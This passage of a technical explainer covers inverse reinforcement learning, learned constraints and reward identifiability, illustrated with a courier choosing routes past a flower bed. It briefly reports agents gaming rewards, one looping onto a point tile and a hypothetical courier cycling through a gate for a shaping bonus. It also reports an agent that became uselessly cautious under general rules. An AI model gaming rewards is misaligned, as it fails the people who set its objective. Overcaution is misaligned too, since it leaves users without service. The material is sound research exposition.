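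The fourth rule explains why RLVP starts with a few scripted demonstrations. In one test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing another file. If it didn't, the change silently failed. The agent never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule, so it never earned credit for reading it. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely. A single demonstration raised success on new examples to 100%. So even with a simple objective and explicit rules, an agent may need a person or, as in this case, a program to show it what to do.

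The same rule is a reason not to replace a written check with another model's judgement. On customer-service tasks, Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a copy of the model that judged its own behaviour. The copy detected every violation, but about 6% of its reports were false. Training with the fixed rule gave 0.38 violations per episode and 33% success, though success varied widely between runs. Training with the copy as judge gave 0.94 violations per episode and no successes.

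Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls and manages accounts for its customers, so the company has an interest in showing that such agents can follow rules. Li and Shi haven't yet tested RLVP on live calls. They also chose the penalties by hand, and finding the right ones automatically is an open problem.

Rules helped least on a simulated airline's customer-service desk. General rules about checking before acting made the agent avoid risky actions altogether, and it soon stopped being useful. Rules taken from the airline's policies, such as not changing basic-economy bookings, worked better, but the average reward rose only to 0.35, compared with 0.50 when the agent learned from results alone. These rules can exclude changes the airline doesn't allow, but they may leave several allowed changes when the customer wants a particular one. Li and Shi note that a rule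 precise enough to identify that change would amount to a description of the task.

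## The case for a known objective with learned restrictions

The objective is often easier to write than the restrictions. The courier's objective is "fewest minutes", but a full list of what the courier must not do could run to pages. So a designer might write the objective by hand and learn only the restrictions from people. Researchers call this constraint inference, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

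Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the shortest description of someone's behaviour is often "a simple reward combined with a set of hard constraints". For a driver, the reward could be for arriving soon, and the constraint could be not running over pedestrians. It would be odd to treat running over a pedestrian as equivalent to a very long delay instead.

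Knowing the objective also lets the designer learn more from the record. Knowing that the person was trying to save time, the designer can infer from each trip along the path that something kept the person off the flower bed, because route A was 2 minutes quicker.

### Finding the missing prohibition

Scobee and Sastry turn this reasoning into an algorithm:

1. Start with an MDP that has the known reward and no restrictions beyond those already in the model.
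2. Work out how probable each trajectory would be if the person were Boltzmann-rational.
3. List the possible prohibitions, each of which rules out one state, one action or one feature. Discard any that the person broke, even once.
4. For each of the others, add up the probability of all the trajectories it would rule out.
5. Adopt the prohibition with the highest total, recalculate the probabilities and repeat until the predictions stop improving by much.

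To see why step 5 picks the highest total, let $C$ be a set of prohibitions that the person never broke. The probability of the demonstrations $D$ is then

$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{\tau \in D} \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\tau)}$$

The rewards in the numerator are fixed, so a prohibition can make the record more probable only by shrinking $Z(C)$. $Z(C)$ shrinks most when the prohibition rules out behaviour that the objective strongly favours but the person never showed.

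Suppose each extra minute halves the odds of a route, as before. With no restrictions, the person would take A on most trips. They took it on only 10%, but because of step 3 even those few trips stop the algorithm from ever prohibiting a crossing. The designer would first have to remove those trips as lapses, which leaves eight trips by B for each one by C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the objective alone | 78% | 20% | 2% |
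| Predicted with crossings prohibited | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| The person's trips, without the crossings | 0% | 89% | 11% |

The prohibition makes a record of nine such trips about 845,000 times as probable. (The match is exact only because the value of a minute came from the same ratio of B to C.)

The algorithm needs a good stopping rule, because prohibiting everything absent from the record would always make the record as probable as possible. Scobee and Sastry measure the distance between the predictions and the record with the KL divergence, and in their main tests they stopped when a new prohibition reduced it by 0.1 or less. Prohibiting crossings reduces it by 1.52. But there is a 35% chance that all nine recorded trips would be by B just by luck. In that case, prohibiting the road as well would reduce the divergence by 0.12, so the algorithm would do so, and the courier would be stuck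 if the path ever closed.

The same trade-off appeared in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where more demonstrations meant fewer false prohibitions. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true prohibitions. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move.

Scobee and Sastry also ran the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, with the floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm correctly inferred that there was something in the middle, though it prohibited only some of the squares the obstacle covered. This was enough to make paths through the others unlikely. It also prohibited three squares that were clear. A lower threshold would have prohibited more of the obstacle's squares, at the risk of more false prohibitions.

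Scobee and Sastry had learned the "known" reward in this experiment, rather than writing it by hand, by applying maximum entropy IRL to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. So in their only test on human behaviour, they inferred first the reward and then the restrictions.

### Neural networks in place of a list

Checking prohibitions one by one is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ to give each action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of its actions' scores, so one forbidden action brings the whole trajectory's score close to zero.

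Training alternates between the policy and the network. The policy collects as much of the known reward as it can under the current restrictions. The network then changes in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}[\nabla \ln \zeta(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla \ln \zeta(\tau)]$$

which raises the scores of what the person did and lowers the scores of what the policy did. Where the two behave alike, the changes cancel. An extra term pulls every score towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to. This is very close to the update in maximum entropy IRL, which also subtracts what the model expects from what the person did.

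One of their tests used a deliberately bad objective. An agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a tile with a dollar sign. Without restrictions, it drove back and forth onto the same tile and scored more than an expert who drove around the track. With restrictions learned from the expert, it drove around the track too. The method also taught two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", not to walk backwards past a certain line.

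However, a simpler method, a version of GAIL that added a learned penalty to the known reward, did just as well on all three tasks. It did worse only when Anwar and colleagues applied the learned restrictions to different robots.

### Learning a budget

It is awkward to have to remove the person's lapses first, because the designer must already know which trips were lapses. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, avoid this by learning a budget, which the person only has to meet on average. Their method fixes the cap and learns what counts towards it, in two alternating steps:

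1. Find the policy that earns the most reward with an expected cost within the cap.
2. Adjust the cost function so that the policies found so far cost as much as possible, while the person's average cost stays within the cap.

Suppose the cap is 0.1. The courier's first policy takes A on every trip. Setting the cost of a crossing to 1 puts this policy far over the cap, while the person, who crosses on 10% of trips, just meets it. The next policy therefore takes A on 10% of trips and B on 90%, the same split as under the hand-written budget.

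This policy is quicker than the person, who made some trips by road. But the method is meant to continue until the policy matches the person's behaviour, and the trips by road are optimal only if the path has a cost too. If the road has no cost, the path's cost must be three-fifths of the flower bed's. Gaurav and colleagues expect this kind of result from imperfect demonstrations, because they suggest that their method would look for restrictions that make the demonstrations optimal. The person may just have wanted a longer walk, but the courier would learn that the path does harm.

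The method worked well in their simulations, where the experts were close to optimal. The learned cost function had a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08 on two grid worlds and two pole-balancing tasks, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method.

### Why one task is not enough

Suppose a kitchen robot watches someone make toast. The person never breaks a plate or opens the freezer, so a ban on opening the freezer fits their behaviour as well as a ban on breaking plates. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a policy with some randomness has a chance of doing almost anything, so the learner can always distinguish it from the person by forbidding whatever the person didn't do. Restrictions learned this way are a poor guide to what is unsafe.

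Their solution is to watch people do several tasks in the same place. Someone fetching ice will open the freezer, but nobody breaks a plate in any task. Each task has its own known reward and policy, but all the policies must obey the same learned restriction.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but doing so counted as a violation. They used ten tasks, each with a different start or goal, and took demonstrations from policies trained not to walk through the walls.

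- A network trained on a single task invented walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks.
- Training ten networks separately and combining their answers didn't work either, whether Kim and colleagues took the average or the strictest answer.
- One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

Recovering a restriction exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, each of which would earn more reward if the restriction were lifted. A maze with 100 squares and four moves would need 400 policies. They consider exact recovery too strict a goal, and instead prove that with enough tasks the learned restriction will, on average, keep a policy about as safe as the experts on new tasks of the same kind.

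A designer who can choose the tasks may need fewer demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that picks the starting points and goals whose demonstrations should most reduce uncertainty about the restriction. For the courier, that would mean asking for a trip on which the lawn is the quickest route. The demonstrators may also want different things. The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) learns each expert's preferences along with the restrictions they all share, though so far only in a grid world.

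### How well the methods work

Constraint inference is hard to test on people because nobody knows exactly which restrictions they follow. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore chose the restrictions themselves in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and trained artificial experts to obey them. Five of their tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and limit how far a robot may move in one direction. Two more use traffic recorded on real highways, with either a speed limit or a minimum distance to other cars.

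The table shows the share of runs in which the trained policy broke the true restriction at least once. The maximum entropy method comes from Anwar and colleagues, and the adversarial method is the version of GAIL. The Bayesian method is Liu and colleagues' own and learns a range of plausible restrictions. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's.

| Task | Maximum entropy | Adversarial | Classifier | Bayesian |
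|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 100% | 58% | 39% |
| Walker | 19% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 42% | 84% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 14% | 33% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 41% | 19% | 33% | 31% |

No method was best on every task, and a low violation rate can mean that the robot did very little. The adversarial method never broke the rule with the walker, but it earned a reward of only 28, compared with 127 for maximum entropy. Even the best violation rate on the highway, 14% of runs, would be far too high for a real car.

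Yang and Sibai (2025) apply learned restrictions to robot control in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They give the example of tailgating, which is easier to avoid than to define. They start with a controller that ignores safety, along with demonstrations that depart from it only where following it would be unsafe. One network learns the restriction from these differences and labels simulated states as safe or unsafe. A second network trained on these labels filters the controller's commands, changing them as little as possible to keep the robot in safe states.

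This works much like a shield, except that nobody has to write the rule. It lacks the shield's guarantee, because a neural network can be wrong about which states are safe. In four simulated systems, including a quadrotor that had to avoid hitting the ground, the filter did about as well as one trained on the true labels.

A robot can also infer what another robot is unable to do. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot estimates the limits of a partner it is physically coupled to. With a pair of mobile robot arms, the error fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight.

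There is less to report for language models. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning restrictions from examples of good and bad behaviour, such as a polite answer and an insulting one. The experiment used a simple text-based navigation task, in which the agent committed fewer violations after the danger zones moved. The framework also learns the reward, so it doesn't rely on a known objective.

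### Constraint inference as ordinary IRL

IRL alternates between adjusting a reward and finding a policy. Most of the later methods add a third layer of optimisation, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier that weights cost against reward. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that this layer is often unnecessary.

They start from Kim and colleagues' formula for a single task:

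$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; \big[J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ is the person's policy, $r$ is the known reward, $c$ is the cost function and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The innermost step finds the policy that does best at the current $\lambda$. The outer steps choose the $c$ and $\lambda$ that make the person's policy compare as well as possible with that policy.

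The theorem's main condition is that the class of cost functions is closed under scaling. In other words, if $c$ is in the class, then so are $2c$, $c/10$ and every other $\lambda c$ with $\lambda \ge 0$. (The class must also be convex, so that it includes any average of two of its members.) The multiplier then makes no difference, and the problem has the same value as

$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi}\; \big[J(\pi_E,\, r - c) - J(\pi,\, r - c)\big]$$

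The two problems have the same value. Setting $\lambda = 1$ in the longer problem gives the shorter one, so the longer one can't have a lower value. It can't have a higher value either, because for any $c$ and $\lambda$, $\lambda c$ is itself one of the available cost functions.

For example, a cost of 1 per crossing with a weight of 5 minutes per unit of cost has the same effect as a cost of 5 with a weight of 1 minute. The training program has to find the weight if a designer has fixed the cost, but if it is also learning the cost, it can learn one of the right size instead.

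The remaining problem is IRL with $r - c$ as the reward. The second half of the theorem states this precisely. If rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with any weights allowed, and the set of policies is compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges), then ordinary IRL solves the constraint inference problem when it searches over cost functions with the known reward subtracted.

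In the courier example, the reward function inferred with maximum entropy IRL penalises a crossing as much as 5 extra minutes. This gives a total reward for each route, and subtracting the known objective from that total leaves the restriction.

| Route | Inferred total reward, in minutes | Known objective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | −4 | −5 |
| B | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| C | −9 | −9 | 0 |

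### Testing the simpler method

Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the five MuJoCo tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, using five random seeds per task. They measured the violation rate and the feasible reward, the reward a robot collects before its first violation. Their basic method was maximum entropy IRL with a learned cost subtracted from the known reward. They mainly compared it with Anwar and colleagues' method, which uses a multiplier.

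They summarised each measure across the tasks in four ways, including the mean and the median. The basic method had a significantly lower violation rate on three of the four summaries. It also tended to earn more feasible reward, though the difference was not always significant. An improved version earned significantly more feasible reward on all four summaries and had a significantly lower violation rate on three.

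The most useful improvement was a term that pulls the cost of the expert's own behaviour towards zero. The other two changes were to estimate future reward and future cost with separate networks, and to reset the last layer of the cost network from time to time. These helped a little, and only in combination.

Liu and colleagues found that unsafe demonstrations made the existing methods worse, and that Anwar and colleagues' method handled them best. Hugessen and colleagues repeated the test on the half-cheetah, with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. Their improved method and Anwar and colleagues' method both kept violations near zero. The improved method earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%. The older version of GAIL collected no feasible reward.

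The results varied a lot between runs. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC for the new one and PPO for the old one, so the multiplier may not explain the difference. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the older method with SAC, it performed poorly. They conclude that plain IRL can compete with constraint inference, but not that it is always better. The theorem therefore supports the simpler method more strongly than the experiments do.

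### What the known objective still adds

If the mathematics is the same, then learning restrictions is a way of learning a reward when the designer already knows part of it, rather than a real alternative to learning a reward. That knowledge is still useful. For the courier, it leaves one weight to learn instead of two.

But any mistake in the known objective ends up in the learned restriction. Suppose the person values walking along the path as much as saving a minute, and the objective leaves this out. The method can only add penalties, so it can't give the path a bonus. Instead, it will add a one-minute penalty to both other routes, and the courier will learn a restriction against using the road. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) makes the related criticism that constraint inference requires someone to separate the task from safety in advance, although people's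 preferences mix the two.

The equivalence doesn't strictly cover Anwar and colleagues' network, because scaling a score between 0 and 1 can take it outside that range. It also doesn't cover several tasks at once, because Kim and colleagues' method gives each task its own penalty weight. Suppose the person crosses flower beds on 10% of trips at two sites, and a crossing saves 2 minutes at one and 7 at the other. A budget of 0.1 crossings per trip fits both sites, but a single penalty of 5 minutes per crossing doesn't, because a courier that minimises time plus penalties would never cross at the first site and would always cross at the second.

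Designers also have to decide how to enforce what they have learned. At the original site, a penalty of 5 minutes and an outright prohibition both keep the courier on the path, because crossing saves only 2 minutes. The two would lead to different behaviour if crossing saved more than 5 minutes, but the record contains no trips like that.

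## Does behaviour determine a single reward?

A longer record of the person's trips would fill some gaps, but no record would be long enough to fill them all. For example, a reward of zero everywhere, which Ng and Russell had to rule out, fits any number of demonstrations. Would unlimited demonstrations and a correct model of how the person chooses be enough for the designer to find the person's reward?

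The zero reward is easier to rule out than other rewards and makes the problem look worse than it is, because it fits all behaviour only if the model allows ties between optimal actions. A Boltzmann-rational courier with a reward of zero would take each of the three routes a third of the time, which doesn't match a record of 10%, 80% and 10%. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about maximum entropy models in general, and criticises the constant-reward example for suggesting that rewards are never identifiable.

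### Potential shaping

Suppose there is a gate one minute from the courier's door. From the gate, it takes 3 more minutes to cross the flower bed or 5 more to follow the path. The road doesn't pass the gate. The three routes still take 4, 6 and 9 minutes. Here are two possible rewards for each leg, in minutes, where crossing the flower bed is as bad as 5 extra minutes.

| Leg | Original reward | Altered reward |
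|---|---|---|
| Door to gate | −1 | +3 |
| Gate to destination, across the flower bed | −8 | −12 |
| Gate to destination, along the path | −5 | −9 |
| Door to destination, by road | −9 | −9 |

The altered reward adds 4 for reaching the gate and subtracts 4 for leaving it, so the totals for A, B and C are still −9, −6 and −9. At the gate, the path is still 3 better than the flower bed. Both rewards lead to the same choices, so no number of trips at this site would distinguish them, even though the altered reward looks like that of someone who enjoys being at the gate.

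This kind of change is called potential shaping. It starts with a potential $\Phi$, which can be any function that gives a number to each state, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the table, $\Phi$ is 4 at the gate and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is 1. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that the additions cancel along any trajectory:

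$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. The final potential is zero if the task ends, and discounting shrinks its contribution to zero if the task goes on forever. Every trajectory from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

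Designers sometimes add shaping on purpose to guide training. Suppose a designer gives the courier a reward of 4 for reaching the gate but forgets to subtract 4 when it leaves. Walking back to the door and returning to the gate takes 2 minutes and earns another 4, so the courier would go back and forth forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to additions that don't come from a potential.

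*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any change apart from shaping and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number can make the optimal policy worse in some environment. Many other changes may still be harmless in a particular environment.

### What a noisy record determines

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a noisy policy. They consider a person who follows the maximum entropy model in a world with finitely many states and actions. The designer knows the person's policy $\pi$, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a number $\lambda$ that sets how random the person's choices are. Even then, the designer can pick any function $v$ as the value of being in each state, and exactly one reward will fit it:

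$$R(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The first term comes from the person's behaviour. The other two are potential shaping, with $-v$ as the potential.

One number per state therefore remains free. In the town with 1,000 junctions and three exits from each, the reward for reaching a given destination has 3,000 numbers, one for each exit. The three probabilities at each junction must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers. The other 1,000 remain free however many trips the designer records. Cao and colleagues explain that a choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of where it leads. For example, a driver may turn into a street because it is pleasant or because of what lies beyond it.

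The original courier problem has only one state, so the only free number is a constant added to all three routes, which doesn't affect the choice between them. But this assumes that the designer knows $\lambda$, which is rarely true. If we write $\beta = 1/\lambda$ for the person's consistency, the record determines only two products:

$$\beta w_m = \ln 2, \qquad \beta w_f = 5 \ln 2$$

| Assumed consistency $\beta$ | Penalty per minute | Penalty per crossing | Minutes per crossing |
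|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 6.93 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.47 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.73 | 5 |

All three rows predict the same shares of A, B and C, so someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly looks the same as someone who cares less but chooses carefully. The trade of 5 minutes per crossing is the same in every row because $\beta$ cancels, and that trade is all the courier needs to choose a route.

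The scale of the reward matters when comparing people. Suppose each extra minute halves the odds that one customer chooses a route, and cuts them to a quarter for another customer. The second customer may care twice as much about time or may be twice as consistent, so the courier can't tell from their choices whose parcel is more urgent.

### Which gaps do harm

Whether a gap matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) count a source of data as good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. They then work out what various sources leave undetermined about the reward, given unlimited data from one environment.

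| Source of data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known consistency | Potential shaping, and how the reward depends on chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
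| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any pieces of trajectories | At least the scale of the reward, and rewards for impossible steps |

When outcomes depend on chance, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the path floods on one trip in five, and the person has to choose a route before finding out whether it has flooded. A reward of −6 for every trip along the path has the same average as −5 for a dry trip and −10 for a flooded one, so the person would behave the same way under either. The difference doesn't matter until floods become more or less common.

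Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. If the person never makes a mistake, their preference for B over A shows only that B is better. If they prefer B in eight comparisons out of nine, the designer can work out that B is 3 minutes better, but only if the person's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on that assumption and on unlimited data.

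Most of these gaps are harmless for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is when the data are error-free comparisons and outcomes depend on chance. Knowing that someone prefers a 4-minute trip to a 6-minute one, and a 6-minute trip to a 9-minute one, doesn't show whether they would accept an even gamble between 4 and 9 minutes instead of a certain 6.

Real systems often fall short of the optimal policy, and then more of the ambiguity in the reward matters. If the designer knows only that B is the best route, rewards of −9, −6 and −9 for A, B and C fit as well as −7, −6 and −100. A perfectly trained courier would take B with either reward. But a badly trained one that never found B would be indifferent between A and C with the first reward and strongly prefer A with the second. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking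 of all policies, not just which ones are best.

### Working with every reward that fits

One response to these gaps is to stop looking for a single reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the whole set of rewards that make a policy optimal before choosing one of them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) explain in *Offline Inverse RL* that recent work estimates this set, called the feasible set, and postpones the choice. But the designer still has to get from the set to a policy. Lazzati and Metelli divide the existing methods into those that use any reward in the set, those that minimise the worst possible loss and those that minimise the average loss.

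For example, if a person always takes route B and the designer assumes this is optimal, the penalty for crossing a flower bed is again equivalent to at least 2 minutes, with no upper limit. If the courier then reaches a site where crossing saves 8 minutes, a method that uses any reward consistent with the person's choice could make it cross or go round. The other methods need an upper limit on the penalty, because otherwise the possible loss from crossing is infinite.

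If the designer sets the limit at 10 minutes, crossing can lose at most 2 minutes and going round can lose up to 6, so the cautious choice is to cross. If the limit is 20, crossing can lose up to 12 minutes and going round still at most 6, so the cautious choice is to go round. Averaging over all the values in the range leads to the same choices. The courier's choice therefore depends on the designer's arbitrary limit, even though the person's behaviour is the same in both cases.

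Treating all rewards within the limits as equally likely also favours some behaviours over others. Suppose we pick the reward for each leg of the gate example at random between −1 and 1. The gate leads to two further options, and the better of two such random numbers averages 1/3. Random rewards therefore favour the gate over the road before we observe any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this kind of bias can occur, and they remove it in the original environment by limiting the values of states and actions instead of the rewards, which gives every policy an equal share of the possible rewards.

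The average of the rewards that fit, called the reward centroid, then has a simple formula. It depends on the model of the person, and leaves out a rescaling that doesn't affect the best policy:

- If the person is optimal, the centroid is 1 for the action they take in each state they visit and 0 for the others.
- In the maximum entropy model, it is $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$.
- In Ramachandran and Amir's model, it is $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ minus the same quantity for the person's most frequent action in that state.

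With the courier's record, the maximum entropy formula gives −2.30 for A, −0.22 for B and −2.30 for C. The best policy for this reward is also optimal for the courier's true reward, as long as the environment stays the same and the model is right. But the centroid depends only on how often the courier took each route, not on minutes or flowers.

Lazzati and Metelli tested their method in small grid worlds after reversing the direction in which each arrow action moved the agent. The resulting policies mostly repeated the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited, and closely resembled policies designed to imitate the expert. Averaging over all the rewards consistent with the data therefore produces behaviour close to copying. That may be a sensible default when nothing else is known, but it doesn't identify the expert's reasons for acting.

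A designer can also narrow the set of possible rewards by adding people who behave differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best policy. Suppose route A takes 4 minutes and includes a crossing, while route B takes 6 minutes. One person always takes B and is optimal, which shows only that avoiding the crossing is worth at least 2 minutes. Another always takes A and is at most 4 minutes worse than optimal. A is then no worse than a 10-minute trip without a crossing, so avoiding the crossing is worth at most 6 minutes.

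Kim and colleagues prove that the set of possible rewards never grows as demonstrators are added, and that with enough variety it can come close to the right set even if none of them is nearly optimal. They also require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale. A reward that is equal for every action still fits, so they need further criteria to avoid choosing it. The stated limits are a bigger difficulty, because somebody has to know that the second person is at most 4 minutes worse than optimal, and that figure depends on the reward the designer is trying to find.

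### How economists fix the missing numbers

Economists found the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people make a series of choices over time. They usually assume people always pick the best option but have private reasons that vary from one occasion to the next. If the effects of those reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as in maximum entropy IRL. Rawat and Rust cite proofs by economists, going back to 1993, that such choices don't determine the reward.

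These economists want to predict behaviour under conditions not yet observed. For example, researchers used data from Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high, to predict what would happen if the government cut them. A reward that only reproduces past choices is little use for this. Rawat and Rust give the example of $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which fits the data perfectly and which they call trivial. The centroid in the maximum entropy model has the same formula.

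The usual remedy is a normalisation, an extra assumption that fixes the free number in each state. Economists often choose an anchor action in each state and assume its reward is known. From that reward and the policy, we can calculate the anchor's long-run value. The choice probabilities then give the values of the other actions, and subtracting the value of what comes later leaves their rewards. A newer alternative is to assume that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state.

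Here are the rewards, in minutes, that each assumption gives for the original courier problem. Each extra minute halves the odds that the courier chooses a route.

| Normalisation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road has a reward of −9 | −9 | −6 | −9 |
| Choosing routes at random has an average reward of 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The two rows differ by 8 for every route, so for a single decision it doesn't matter which assumption is right. With several decisions, a wrong assumption can add a different error in each state. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model would still fit past behaviour perfectly but could make wrong predictions about new conditions.

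Even the figure of 5 minutes per crossing depends on the assumption that the path and the road differ only in time. Suppose the person also dislikes traffic, and taking the road bothers them as much as $z$ extra minutes. The preference for B over C then reflects $3 + z$ minutes instead of 3, and a crossing is worth $5 + z$ minutes. The record of three routes fits every value of $z$ equally well.

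In some situations, it is more believable to fix the value of one choice in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments. The study assumes that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, good or bad, so the value of stopping is set to zero. The courier's record has no comparable option of abandoning the delivery.

Other predictions don't need a normalisation. If the road closed and nothing else changed, every reward that fits the courier's record would predict eight trips along the path for each one across the flower bed. Rawat and Rust cite research that identifies more general classes of predictions that are the same for every reward that fits.

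### More varied data

A designer who doesn't want to guess how much the person dislikes traffic could look for a second site where the path and the road take equally long. If the person took both equally often there, traffic wouldn't matter and the original 5 minutes would stand. Suppose instead that they took the path twice as often. Then $z$ minutes correspond to odds of 2 to 1, while $3 + z$ minutes correspond to the original 8 to 1. This gives $z = 1.5$, so a crossing is worth 6.5 minutes. (The calculation assumes that the person is equally consistent at both sites.)

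Using different kinds of data from the same site may help less. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources narrows the set of possible rewards further when each rules out rewards that the other allows, but they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment.

Cao and colleagues show that if two people have the same reward but different discount factors, or face different transition probabilities, their policies usually determine the reward up to a constant. The differences must be large and varied enough that no shaping term could fit both people's behaviour.

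For instance, different discount factors can distinguish the two rewards in the gate example. Suppose an impatient person plans to continue along the path and gives half as much weight to whatever happens after the gate.

| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going through the gate | $-1 - 0.5 \times 5 = -3.5$ | $3 - 0.5 \times 9 = -1.5$ |
| Going by road | −9 | −9 |
| Predicted odds of choosing the gate | 45 to 1 | 181 to 1 |

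A patient person would choose the gate at odds of 8 to 1 under either reward, so only the impatient person's trips can be used to tell the two rewards apart.

A deadline can have a similar effect within one environment. With many decisions left, a person's choices depend heavily on what may come later, but the last choice depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the final state. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the person until the deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the designer knows the value of each final state and the reward doesn't change over time. The person must also be able to reach every state by a sufficiently varied set of routes. *Learning True Objectives*, by Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, gives algebraic conditions for several kinds of identifiability in problems with a fixed end.

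Assuming that the reward depends only on the state, as AIRL's guarantee does, also helps but isn't always enough. Suppose a courier alternates between an office and a warehouse, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 9 to the reward for being at the office and subtracting 10 at the warehouse doesn't change the courier's choices, because $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. Cao and colleagues prove that, when actions have deterministic outcomes, the designer can identify such a reward only if the available choices link all the states together. Two states are linked if different actions from the same state can lead to them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The courier never has a choice between going to the office and the warehouse, so those two states aren't linked.

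With real data, the two environments also need to differ substantially. If they are nearly identical, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward. There may also be no single reward that fits the person's behaviour in both environments. In that case, either the person wanted different things in each or the model of how they choose is wrong.

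## Can a person's wants be told apart from their mistakes?

Every value inferred so far for the flower bed assumes that the person knows how long the three routes take. If they are wrong about route A, the same record has a different meaning.

### A false belief about route A

Suppose a colleague once told the person that route A takes 9 minutes, and the person has never timed it. They then believe that A and C are equally slow. Since they take A and C equally often, the flower bed makes no difference to them. If each extra minute halves the odds of a route, as before, someone who cared only about these believed times would take A, B and C in the ratio 1 to 8 to 1, which matches the recorded 10%, 80% and 10%.

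More generally, if the person believes that A takes $t$ minutes, the record implies that a crossing is as bad as $9 - t$ extra minutes. The courier knows that A takes 4 minutes, so it should cross the flower bed if a crossing is less bad than 2 extra minutes.

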